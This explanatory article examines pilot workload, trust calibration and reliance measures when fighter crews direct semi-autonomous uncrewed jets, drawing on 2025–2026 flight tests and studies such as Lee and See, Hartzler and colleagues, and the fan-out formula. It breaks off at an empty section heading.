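# Pilot workload, trust and the detection of faulty or compromised AI in manned-unmanned teaming

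## What is manned-unmanned teaming, and what does the crew do in it?

Manned-unmanned teaming is the use of crewed and uncrewed aircraft on one mission, with the crew directing the uncrewed ones. Some services now prefer the term "crewed-uncrewed teaming". Army helicopter crews have worked with reconnaissance drones for more than a decade, but fighter pilots are only starting to work with uncrewed aircraft, almost entirely in tests. The US Air Force plans to field about 1,000 semi-autonomous jets, called collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), to fly with its fighter pilots. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, these jets should fly themselves and carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with minimal direction from the pilots they accompany, at roughly a third of the price of an F-35 fighter.

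Teaming is attractive because it gives a pilot more missiles. An F-22 fighter holds six AIM-120 medium-range missiles in its internal bays, and the YFQ-44A Fury, one of the two new uncrewed jets, should eventually carry up to four. Chip.pl's *Wystarczyło wydać rozkaz. Pilot myśliwca zrobił coś wyjątkowego z wojskowym dronem* (2026) calculates that a pilot directing two Furies would have fourteen missiles. The pilot could also send the Furies ahead while staying farther from the enemy. But the pilot has no more attention than before. One person still has to fly the fighter, watch for threats and decide what to attack, and now also has to judge whether the software flying the other aircraft is doing its job. That software is the pilot's AI companion, a term that also covers software that flies the crew's own aircraft or gives the crew advice.

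### One task, from order to decision

The following mission is invented, but tests in 2025 and 2026 included most of its parts. A pilot alone in a fighter suspects that hostile aircraft are approaching from behind a bank of cloud. Searching with the fighter's own radar would give away its position. So the pilot selects an uncrewed jet on a cockpit tablet, marks an area of sky and orders the jet to patrol there and look, without specifying headings or throttle settings.

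Military Aerospace describes three functions that carry out the pilot's choice. A command layer in the crewed aircraft turns the choice into a task, such as moving to a waypoint (a set point on a route) or starting a coordinated manoeuvre. A data link, which in some tests runs through satellites in low orbit, sends the task to the uncrewed jet. The jet's autonomy layer is software that picks the turns, height and speed for the task, within limits and control rules that engineers validated beforehand.

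In the patrol area, the jet's infrared sensor picks up a warm object. The sensor emits nothing that an enemy could detect, but on its own it measures direction far better than distance, so the software has to estimate the range. The MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet made by General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI), stands in for CCA in many tests. GA-ASI (2026) reported using infrared sensing and ranging from a single MQ-20 during a large exercise on 24 February 2026. In the invented mission, the software now sends the fighter a track, which is a running estimate of where the object is, how high and how fast it is flying, and perhaps what it is.

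The pilot has to decide whether to trust the track. Accepting it and setting up an attack is quick. Switching on the fighter's radar to confirm it takes longer and reveals the fighter, and sending the jet back for a second look takes time the pilot may not have. Ignoring the track is harmless if it is false but could be disastrous if it is real. The pilot has not seen what the sensor picked up, and a symbol on the display may look the same whether it represents a bomber, the output of a failing sensor or a position that an enemy has fed into the link. If the track does lead to an attack, the decision to release a weapon rests exclusively with a human operator, according to officials in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

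### Flying a drone and supervising one

In remote piloting, a person somewhere else steers the aircraft through a radio link, watching its camera and instruments and moving the controls. This occupies the person's hands and eyes almost continuously. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* pointed out that a fighter pilot is already flying an aircraft, managing sensor data, assessing threats and deciding on weapons release, so flying a drone by hand as well is nearly impossible.

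Supervisory control avoids this problem. The person sets goals, monitors how the automation pursues them, and intervenes when something goes wrong or the plan changes. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* described the pilot in a 2025 F-22 demonstration as "on the loop", common shorthand for a supervisor who can step in but doesn't have to approve every action, as a pilot "in the loop" would.

A pilot can supervise an uncrewed aircraft closely or loosely. Moving a waypoint is close to steering, while an order to patrol an area and engage airborne threats leaves the route, the search and much of the timing to the software. In a flight that GA-ASI (2026) described, an F-22 pilot sent an MQ-20 both kinds of order. A pilot who adjusts a route every half minute is supervising, and so is one who gives a single order and looks away for ten minutes, but the second has more time for the fight and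 knows less about what the uncrewed aircraft is doing.

Faults are also harder to notice when monitoring an aircraft than when flying it. A pilot flying by hand tests the aircraft with every correction and will probably feel a sluggish response at once, whereas a supervisor has to look for problems between other tasks. How often pilots will do so is an open question. In *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026), Col. Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force's acquisition head for fighters, said of pilots new to CCA that at first "they wanted to control every minute thing that the CCA was doing", but that they dismissed the information as they grew more comfortable. They may have learned which details they could do without, or they may merely have stopped checking. Helfrich's recollection fits either explanation, and choosing between them would require records of what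 the pilots looked at and what they missed.

### Three arrangements

By manned-unmanned teaming, most people mean a crew directing separate uncrewed aircraft. Research on the subject also draws on two other arrangements. In one, the AI flies the crew's own aircraft. The US Air Force has done this with the X-62A, a modified F-16 whose software has flown practice dogfights while safety pilots sat ready to take over. In the other, the AI only makes recommendations, such as which of four contacts to attack first, which way to turn from a missile, or when to head home given the remaining fuel.

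The crew can perceive much more in some of these arrangements than in others. Pilots inside an AI-flown aircraft can feel a turn begin and take the controls, but they may have only a second or two to correct a bad manoeuvre close to the ground or another aircraft, and they are aboard if it crashes. A pilot directing a separate jet survives its crash but knows only what the link delivers, which may arrive late or, under jamming, not at all. A recommendation has no effect until the pilot acts on it, so the pilot always has a chance to check it, but a busy pilot may accept it without checking.

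A single mission can combine all of these. An uncrewed jet might send a track, software in the fighter might recommend attacking it, and the autopilot might fly the fighter while the pilot reads the track and the recommendation. People riding in an AI-flown jet react to acceleration and to how close other aircraft are. A pilot reading a tablet does not have those reactions, so the results of experiments in AI-flown jets can be applied only cautiously to pilots directing separate aircraft.

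### Workload, trust and the words for error

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that current tasks take up. A pilot holding position behind a tanker to refuel has a high workload and little capacity left for a message from an uncrewed jet, even though nobody is shooting. Stress is the bodily and mental response to threat, time pressure or demands that a person feels unable to meet. When a missile warning sounds, the pilot's heart rate may jump even if the only task left is a well-practised turn. Workload and stress can each occur without the other, but combat tends to bring both, so it is hard to tell afterwards which one changed a pilot's behaviour.

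Trust is the crew's attitude that the AI will help them reach their goal when they are uncertain and vulnerable. The pilot behind the cloud bank, for example, believes that the uncrewed jet will find whatever is there. Trustworthiness is a property of the AI, the degree to which it actually performs as the crew needs in the conditions at hand. Either can change without the other. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A, the other of the two new jets, crashed in California shortly after takeoff, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that test flights resumed after about six weeks with a software fix. The fix presumably made the aircraft more trustworthy, but a pilot who had heard about the crash and not the fix might well have trusted it less. Researchers use the term "trust calibration" for the match between trust and what the AI can do.

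A crew relies on the AI when they accept its output, or leave a task to it, without checking. A pilot who sets up an attack on an unconfirmed track is relying on the AI, but may not trust it at all and may simply have had no time to confirm the track. Another pilot may trust the AI completely and still confirm every track because squadron rules require it. Measuring reliance therefore requires a record of what the crew did, which a questionnaire about trust cannot replace.

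A miss is a failure to report something that is there, as when the jet patrolling behind the cloud does not report the bomber. A false alarm is a report of something that is not there, such as a hostile aircraft where there is only an airliner. Designers can usually reduce misses by letting the software report on weaker evidence, but this causes more false alarms. The effect on the pilot depends heavily on how rare enemy aircraft are. As an invented example, suppose the software examines 10 hostile aircraft and 200 harmless ones, reports 9 of the 10, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The pilot then receives 19 alarms, 10 of them false, even though the software was right about 95 per cent of the harmless aircraft. After a day of this, the pilot may start to discount alarms, including real ones.

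The terms "miss" and "false alarm" also apply to the pilot's monitoring of the AI. It is a miss if the pilot does not notice that the jet's sensor has failed. A pilot who pulls a working jet off its task has acted on a false alarm and lost the use of the jet.

### Where practice stands in late 2026

Helicopter crews have the longest experience with manned-unmanned teaming. The two people in a US Army AH-64E Apache can watch video from an MQ-1C Gray Eagle drone, steer its camera and, at the helicopter's highest supported level of control, direct its flight. Much of this is closer to remote piloting than to what fighter pilots now test. One crew member can also operate the drone while the other flies, which is impossible in a single-seat fighter. Outside the United States, Australian operators aboard an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft have directed Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat in tests. Tom's Hardware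 mentions Swedish and Chinese experiments with ground operations in which one operator commands several drones. Dutch air force personnel attended a July 2026 exercise with YFQ-44As in Nevada, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026), and the Netherlands and the United States are working on semi-autonomous systems that can share data in combined operations.

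The US Air Force wants the F-22 to be the first fighter to work with CCA. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* explained that this choice is technically awkward because the aircraft's communications are older than the F-35's and its pilots strictly limit radio emissions to stay hidden. In October 2025, over the Nevada Test and Training Range, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 through new software-defined radios in both aircraft. An F-22 and an MQ-20 flew together again in February 2026, from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilot ordered the MQ-20 to perform tactical manoeuvres, change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and carry out tasks against airborne threats. GA-ASI's president called the execution "flawless", but the company did not publish how many orders the pilot had to repeat or correct.

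A test in May 2026 extended the arrangement to the F-35, but the fighter was parked, which some accounts leave out. Its pilot sat in the cockpit and sent tablet commands by satellite to an airborne MQ-20 during a 3.5-hour flight, Airforce Technology reported. The MQ-20 sent back tracks with location, altitude and velocity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. GA-ASI (2026) specified that these were ADS-B tracks, which come from signals that aircraft broadcast about their own position. Hostile fighters do not broadcast their position this way, so the pilot had no doubtful track to judge, and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time. The test checked the link and the software, and it provides no evidence about workload in the air.

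In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force ordered production of the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril (the prototypes were called the YFQ-42 and YFQ-44). The service's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The Air Force buys the mission software separately. Six companies may supply it, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing in funded six-month rounds. The Air Force expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A common government architecture should let software from any of the six run on different aircraft. Shield AI hopes to see an aircraft fly a sortie, receive a software update overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. A pilot could then trust the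 AI because of experience with a version that has since been replaced.

The most advanced flight of a fighter with a CCA took place in October 2026, when an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in the air. The pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", as the Air Force put it, giving high-level directives that the YFQ-44A's software interpreted and carried out in real time, according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. Airforce Technology noted that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the simulated combat tasks. The Air Force also gave no details of the autonomy software, but Shield AI has since told Defense Daily that its Hivemind software executed the pilot's directives (*Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*).

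In a separate test on 26 October, Hivemind flew several CCA in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. The company did not say how many aircraft took part or what type they were. One fighter pilot directing several CCA in a fight would be a harder case than either test, and the October flight with the F-22 gives little basis for predicting how it would go. Chip.pl noted that the Air Force has released no figures on the delay in the link, how often the pilot had to intervene, or how much each additional aircraft would add to the pilot's workload.

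## What is calibrated trust, and how is it measured in a cockpit?

A pilot's trust in an AI is well calibrated when it matches what the AI can do. Measuring calibration therefore requires measuring both the pilot's trust and the AI's capability, but most available methods measure only trust. For example, if the Air Force had published how often the F-22 pilot overrode the YFQ-44A in October 2026, the number would not have shown whether the pilot trusted the jet's software too much, too little or about right, because that depends on how well the software was flying when the pilot did not override it.

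### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Researchers who study trust in the cockpit mostly use definitions from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. Lee and See describe two ways trust can be poorly calibrated. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities, and it can lead people to rely on automation when they shouldn't. They cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the automation's capabilities, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

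A pilot's trust can be about right on average even when it is wrong nearly all the time. Suppose an uncrewed jet's infrared sensor identifies 95 per cent of aircraft correctly in clear air but only 55 per cent through thin cloud, while the pilot expects 80 per cent in clear air and 75 per cent in cloud. If the jet spends equal time in both, the pilot's average expectation of 77.5 per cent is close to the sensor's average accuracy of 75 per cent, but the pilot trusts the sensor too little in clear air and far too much in cloud. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

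Specificity describes what trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, a pilot might trust the jet to hold formation but doubt its identification of targets. With low functional specificity, the pilot has one opinion of the whole aircraft, so a clumsy turn may make the pilot doubt a good track. Trust with high temporal specificity follows the AI's capability from moment to moment, dropping when jamming begins and recovering when it stops. Trust with low temporal specificity responds only to long-term changes, which would be a problem with the overnight software updates that Shield AI hopes to make.

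### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See identify three kinds of information that people base their trust in automation on. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for and whether the crew is using it that way.

The pilot waiting behind the cloud bank could accept the uncrewed jet's track on any of three grounds. The jet's last twenty tracks may all have been right (performance). The pilot may know how the software estimates range from direction measurements, and see that the jet is flying a path that makes the estimate reliable (process). Or the pilot may know that the designers built the system to find bombers at about this distance (purpose).

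These grounds fail in different circumstances. Twenty correct tracks in clear weather are weak evidence about a track through cloud. A pilot who understands how the jet estimates range can predict that the estimate will be poor in some conditions before seeing a bad track, but one who knows only the jet's record has to wait for the mistakes. A pilot who knows the jet's purpose can recognise that a new task, such as searching for vehicles on the ground, is outside what it was designed for, even if nothing has gone wrong.

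People also infer one kind of information from another. A pilot who watches the jet turn away from a threat several times may conclude that the software prioritizes its own survival, and then guess, perhaps wrongly, how it will behave when ordered to hold position. Lee and See argue that trust suffers when such inferences conflict with what people observe, and that trust tends to be fragile when it has a single basis and stable when it has several. A pilot with several reasons to trust the AI will probably regain trust quickly after one false track, but may also take longer to accept that the AI has deteriorated.

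The scheme is still in use. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applied it to more than 200 hours of test flights of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot in control.

### Calculating over-reliance and under-reliance

To see whether a crew relies on the AI appropriately, researchers have to separate its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Suppose a crew in a simulator receives 100 recommendations, and the experimenters know that 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The crew accepts 75 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the crew accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that it rejects:

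over-reliance = 15 / 20 = 75 per cent

under-reliance = (80 − 75) / 80 = 5 / 80 = 6.25 per cent

The crew accepted 90 of the 100 recommendations, so its overall acceptance rate is 90 per cent. That figure hides both errors because it combines them in one sum:

acceptance rate = 0.8 × (1 − under-reliance) + 0.2 × over-reliance = 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90

Many pairs of error rates satisfy this equation. The table compares crew A, the crew in the example, with two other crews that received the same recommendations and also accepted 90 of them.

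| Crew | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 15 | 90% | 75% | 6.25% | 20 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0% | 10 |
| C | 70 | 20 | 90% | 100% | 12.5% | 30 |

Crew C made three times as many errors as crew B. Crew A made 20, the same number it would have made by accepting all 100 recommendations without checking them. But the errors were of a different mix, because it accepted 15 wrong recommendations instead of 20 and rejected 5 right ones. Whether this was an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is. Accepting a wrong recommendation might mean attacking an airliner, while rejecting a right one might mean losing ten seconds or overlooking a bomber.

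A crew's acceptance rate can match the AI's accuracy even when the crew is poorly calibrated. Suppose the AI makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and the crew accepts 80 per cent at random. On average, the crew would accept 64 of the 80 right recommendations and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, which is the same rate for both.

With only 20 wrong recommendations, a measured over-reliance of 75 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 53 to 89 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The problem gets worse as the AI improves, because mistakes become rarer. If the AI were right 99 times out of 100, experimenters would need 2,000 recommendations to collect 20 mistakes. The two rates also don't show whether the crew checked a recommendation before accepting it. A crew that checked all 15 of the wrong recommendations it accepted may need better information, while a crew that checked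 none of them may need more time or a reason to check.

### Questionnaires after the mission

The most common way to measure trust is with a questionnaire after the mission. One example is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which has 12 statements that people rate on a seven-point scale. Other questionnaires, given beforehand, measure a person's general propensity to trust automation. Questionnaires are cheap and need no equipment in the cockpit, but each answer given afterwards covers a whole mission in which trust may have risen and fallen several times. The answer may reflect the last thing that went wrong, how the mission turned out, or what the person thinks of automation in general.

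Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, had trouble detecting even a large difference in reliability this way. They wanted a dependable method of producing high and low trust for later experiments. Twenty-two US Army operators of Shadow and Gray Eagle drones worked for an hour in the Army's drone simulator. Their main task was to search for an important target in an area full of civilians. Meanwhile, they had to confirm or deny an automated aid's reports of armoured personnel carriers. The aid was 90 per cent accurate for eleven operators and 70 per cent accurate for the other eleven.

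The two groups' average scores did not differ detectably on the checklist or on a second trust questionnaire. The p-values were 0.77 and 0.82, so differences at least this large would appear in most such experiments even if accuracy had no effect. The groups did differ on two individual questions. Operators with the better aid rated it 0.91 points higher for analysing problems consistently, and were more willing to believe it over themselves when uncertain, by 1.36 points.

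Wilson and colleagues also found that accuracy affected trust more when operators were tired. Trust in the two aids differed by 5.02 points among the most fatigued operators, compared with 0.41 among the least fatigued. But dividing 22 people between two aids and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average. With so few people and so many questions, some differences will appear by chance. The fatigue result is therefore weak evidence, though it is worth testing in a larger experiment.

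The experiment also does not show that reliability has no effect on trust. Earlier meta-analyses, which Wilson and colleagues cite, found performance to be one of the strongest influences on trust. Pandemic restrictions ended recruitment before it reached the planned 34 people. With 11 in each group, an ordinary statistical test would have about a four in ten chance of missing even the large effect they had expected, and the effect they observed was much smaller. Each operator also used only one aid, and someone who has never seen the 90 per cent version may find the 70 per cent version acceptable.

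Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested seventeen Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, in a desktop simulation. The aviators handled four tasks at once: monitoring systems, answering communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any of these to automation. Each aviator completed two trials with automation that was 70 per cent reliable and two with automation that was 90 per cent reliable, and the researchers compared what the aviators reported with how they behaved.

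Aviators with a higher propensity to trust automation reported more trust after the trials. But neither propensity nor reported trust predicted how long they left the automation on, and they used the less reliable automation about as much as the more reliable one. The trials lasted only about five minutes, which may have been too short for the aviators to learn the difference in reliability, and a sample of 17 could miss a weak relationship. Even so, these results cast doubt on using a trust questionnaire to predict what a pilot will do.

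### A rating during the mission

Asking people to rate their trust during the mission avoids some of the problems with memory. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS), a rating from 1 (no trust in the AI's recommendations) to 5 (total trust). One key raises the rating by a point, another lowers it and a third leaves it unchanged. People can change the rating whenever they like, and a prompt flashes 30 seconds after each report. Each rating stands until the next, so researchers can compare it with what the person was doing at the time.

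Hartzler and colleagues tested CONS in a simulation of search and rescue after a tornado in Houston. They analysed data from 28 adults, of whom 11 had served in the military and only five had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators. Participants directed drones to find survivors and then deliver water, food or medical supplies. Each completed four 12-minute missions. Two used four drones, and the other two used eight drones over a larger search area.

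During the missions, the AI suggested flight paths. Good suggestions led a drone with supplies directly to a survivor who needed them, while poor ones might take it out of the search area or through smoke. The suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes, and the experimenters had not told participants that the quality would vary. Participants could inspect a path on the map before deciding, or accept or reject it without looking. Hartzler and colleagues interpreted accepting without looking as a sign of high trust, inspecting as moderately low trust, and rejecting without looking as very low trust. They did not count the decision made after inspection as a measure of trust, because by then the participant was judging the path itself.

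Participants accepted suggestions unread more often when their ratings were high. But they inspected 81 per cent of the 841 sets of suggestions. They decided on only 119 sets without looking, and rejected 96 of those. The evidence about blind acceptance, the behaviour that matters most for over-reliance, therefore comes from just 23 cases. Hartzler and colleagues suspected that the workload had been too low. Participants had time to check nearly everything, so they rarely had to decide whether to trust the AI.

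The ratings varied only slightly with the quality of the suggestions. In the first three minutes of a mission, they averaged 2.98 on a five-point scale when the suggestions were good and 2.66 when they were poor. When a mission began with poor suggestions, participants also rejected more of the good ones over the whole mission. This looks like the low temporal specificity that Lee and See described, since the AI's capability changed every three minutes and people's responses lagged behind.

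Ratings can lag behind changes in trust. Participants often ignored the prompts until a researcher reminded them aloud, so an old rating might mean that their trust was stable or that they were busy. The reminders may also have added to their workload. A person who gives the AI a low rating may simply be confident of finding a better path alone. Hartzler and colleagues did not measure self-confidence or perceived risk in this experiment, but recommended doing so in future ones. They also suggested a simpler choice between trust and no trust for use in the field, which seems sensible because a fighter pilot would struggle to press a key every 30 seconds during a dogfight.

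### Gaze, disengagement and the heart

Researchers can also infer trust from what pilots do. Ranes and colleagues recommend measures such as whether people follow the automation's recommendations, whether they hand over tasks they could do themselves, how often they override the automation, and how quickly they respond to its alerts. None of these interrupts the pilot. But as Lee and See pointed out, trust is an attitude, and workload, self-confidence and lack of time all affect whether people act on it. The aviators in the 2025 experiment followed more of the automation's prompts when their workload was higher, but their reported trust had no detectable effect on how many they followed.

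The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory made the most ambitious attempt to measure trust from behaviour, and did so in live flight. The work was for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme in which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, develops AI for dogfighting. The AI is supposed to fly the dogfight while the pilot manages the wider battle, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Air Force test pilots flew in the laboratory's L-29, a two-seat jet trainer with cockpit sensors that measured their physiological responses. A safety pilot in the front seat made the control inputs the AI chose, so it seemed to the pilot being evaluated that the AI was flying, according to TWZ's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights* (2021).

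Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, reported an experiment with nine evaluation pilots and nine live-flight combat scenarios. The pilots worked on a mission-management task while monitoring an AI's dogfight against another aircraft. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, mental workload and task performance. From these flights they derived three possible indicators of trust: whether pilots disengaged the AI, how much they cross-checked it, and how hard they were working. The researchers could calculate the indicators in real time, and used conventional trust questionnaires to validate them.

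This was an advance over asking pilots after landing, because it took place in the air, with professional pilots, where a bad manoeuvre could hurt them. But Highland and colleagues acknowledged that they still had to classify the trust they measured as appropriate trust, overtrust or undertrust. Validating an indicator against questionnaires does not solve that problem, because a questionnaire mostly measures how much a pilot trusts the AI, and an indicator that agreed with it perfectly would measure the same thing. The test pilots may also have checked the AI more than squadron pilots would, because they look for faults in aircraft for a living. They could also trust the human pilot at the controls in the front seat.

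Dan Javorsek, then ACE's programme manager, told The Next Web (2021) that the sensors showed how much a pilot was "checking on the autonomy by looking outside the window", which researchers could compare with the time spent on battle management. By this gaze measure, a pilot who looks outside for 5 seconds in a minute presumably trusts the AI more than one who looks outside for 30. But the difference may come from workload, if the first pilot is struggling with a difficult task or the second has finished an easy one. Pilots also look outside from habit or to find the opponent, and they can look straight at a developing problem without recognising it.

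A pilot's trust in the AI is easier to judge when the pilot disengages it than when the pilot leaves it on, although a safety rule may have required the disengagement. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A, the modified F-16 in which AI later flew dogfights for ACE, could disengage the AI independently but never had to during those fights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The AI may have flown well throughout, and the pilots may have been right to leave it alone, but complacent pilots would have produced the same record. To tell good judgement from complacency, researchers would have to know whether the pilots should have taken over at any point.

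Workload is a still less direct sign of trust. A pilot who distrusts an AI presumably works harder to monitor it, so low workload may indicate trust, but combat also adds to workload. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a University of Iowa thesis, set out to determine how the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the pilot's other tasks affect workload while an AI flies. If workload rises whenever the aircraft get close, a trust measure based on workload will show trust falling at close range, even if the pilot's opinion of the AI has not changed.

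Heart measures have the same weakness, and in a fighter, hard turns also strain the heart. A raised heart rate may reflect fear of the AI, fear of the enemy, or a turn at six times the force of gravity. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their analysis because, they argue, such measures reflect arousal, which has more to do with stress than with trust. Hartzler and colleagues recorded heart rate and skin conductance alongside the CONS ratings, but did not analyse the heart and skin data in their 2023 paper.

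### Which measures capture calibration?

The over-reliance and under-reliance rates come closest of these measures to capturing calibration, because they compare each of the crew's decisions with whether the AI was right. They measure reliance, not trust, so experimenters also have to record whether the crew had time to check the AI's output and whether they did.

CONS can capture part of calibration if the experimenters know how good the AI is at each moment. They can then see whether trust rises and falls with capability, and how quickly. But they can't tell whether a particular rating is correct, because nobody has established whether an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time deserves a 3 or a 4. Asking pilots how many of the next ten tracks they expect the AI to get right would help, because researchers could compare the answer directly with the number that were right.

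By themselves, questionnaires, gaze, disengagements and heart measures show at best how much pilots trust the AI. Smith and Schnell reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* that pilots' trust rose when a system guided their attention, but a rise is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the AI too little before. Gaze could be more informative in an experiment with deliberate faults. If pilots looked at the AI's flying more often when it flew badly and less often when it flew well, their checking would at least vary with its capability. The Air Force Test Pilot School held a simulator event in January 2023 to assess how well pilots and AI agents were aligned, and DARPA reported plans for trust-calibration flights in the X-62A later that year.

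The Pentagon regards measuring trust as a problem in its own right. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that it established a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023. On operational flights, the hardest part of the measurement will probably be finding out when the AI was right. A simulator's designers know which tracks are false because they put them there. After a real patrol, someone would have to establish what each track had been, including those the pilot ignored and nobody investigated.

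## How much work does directing uncrewed aircraft add under stress?

The US Air Force has released no workload measurements from its flights of an F-22 directing an uncrewed jet. The best available estimates come from a computer model of a pilot with three uncrewed aircraft and from a German simulator experiment, but neither measured the added work directly. The model compares a pilot who has uncrewed aircraft with one who has none, but nobody flew the case without them. The German pilots had uncrewed aircraft on every mission, so the experiment offers no comparison with flying alone.

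### Competing tasks

A pilot can listen to a radio call while turning the aircraft, but can't read a tablet while watching an opponent through the canopy. The psychologist Christopher Wickens explained such differences with multiple resource theory, which holds that people have several limited pools of mental capacity and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pool. The theory separates seeing from hearing, spatial information from words, and perceiving and thinking from responding. It also separates responses made by hand from those made by voice.

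Marking a patrol area on a tablet requires the pilot's eyes, a hand and some spatial thinking, all of which the pilot also needs to fly the fighter. A spoken order would free the eyes and the hand, but the pilot would still have to decide what to order, and speaking would interfere with using the radio and with remembering words or numbers.

Directing several aircraft adds the work of switching between them. Suppose one jet runs low on fuel while a second is searching for a target. After dealing with the fuel problem, the pilot has to find the second jet on the display, remember what it was doing and work out what has changed. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in a minute, so the position the pilot remembers may now be badly wrong. The pilot may not realise this, because an outdated memory can feel as certain as a fresh one.

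### What stress adds

Stress differs from workload in that it depends on what the pilot stands to lose as well as on the tasks. Much of the evidence on acute stress comes from people who were not pilots. In a 1971 experiment by Gershon Weltman and colleagues, people in a pressure chamber wrongly believed they were undergoing a simulated dive. They became worse at noticing lights at the edge of their vision, but not at a central task. In 1987 Giora Keinan found that students threatened with electric shocks often chose an answer before considering all the alternatives. Charles Morgan and colleagues found that Special Operations soldiers had poorer working memory during highly stressful survival training.

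In 2015, Samuel Vine and colleagues gave sixteen commercial pilots an engine failure on take-off in a simulator. Pilots who felt that the demands exceeded their ability to cope flew worse and controlled their attention less well. But this was a correlation, and weaker pilots may have correctly judged that they would struggle.

None of these findings comes from aircrew in combat. If they apply to fighter pilots, a pilot's attention will probably narrow to the opponent or the missile, leaving little for the uncrewed jet. A pilot under stress may also take longer to recall what the jet was doing, and may send it the first order that comes to mind. Simulators can make pilots very busy but can't put them in danger, so workload measured in a simulator probably understates how hard the same tasks are in combat.

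### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can direct the fan-out. A simple formula estimates it from two times:

N = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to deal with it. Suppose an uncrewed jet can be left alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 10 seconds. While the first jet flies unattended, the pilot can deal with six others for 10 seconds each and then return to the first, so N is 7.

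That calculation assumes that the pilot has nothing else to do. Suppose flying and fighting leave only 40 per cent of the pilot's time. Each jet needs 10 seconds of attention in every 70-second cycle, and the pilot can spare 28 seconds per cycle:

0.4 × (60 + 10) / 10 = 2.8

The pilot can therefore direct two aircraft, with a little time left over. These inputs are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the pilot needs another 10 seconds to work out what each jet is doing before giving it an order, the interaction time doubles to 20 seconds and the capacity falls to 0.4 × 80 / 20 = 1.6, so the pilot can direct only one aircraft. Mary Cummings and colleagues, who studied operators directing several drones, extended the formula to include this kind of delay and the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator's attention.

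The formula also uses averages, but the demands of a fight tend to arrive at the same time. If enemy fighters appear and three jets need new orders at once, the third has to wait while the pilot deals with the other two. Those two orders take 20 seconds of attention, or 50 seconds of real time if the pilot can spare only 40 per cent of their attention. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 300 metres per second each would close 30 kilometres in that time. The pilot's spare time may also come in fragments of three or four seconds, each too short to complete an order.

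Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable work. A jet on patrol might fly safely alone for ten minutes, but a pilot who wants to notice a failed sensor within 30 seconds has to check the jet at least every 30 seconds. With a neglect time of 30 seconds, the capacity in the first example drops from 2.8 to 1.6. A pilot can direct more aircraft by checking each one less often, but a fault may then go undetected for longer.

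In other respects the formula is too pessimistic. It treats interactions as happening one at a time, although a pilot can speak an order while turning. It also counts vehicles separately, even when a single order can direct a whole group.

### A modelled pilot with three uncrewed aircraft

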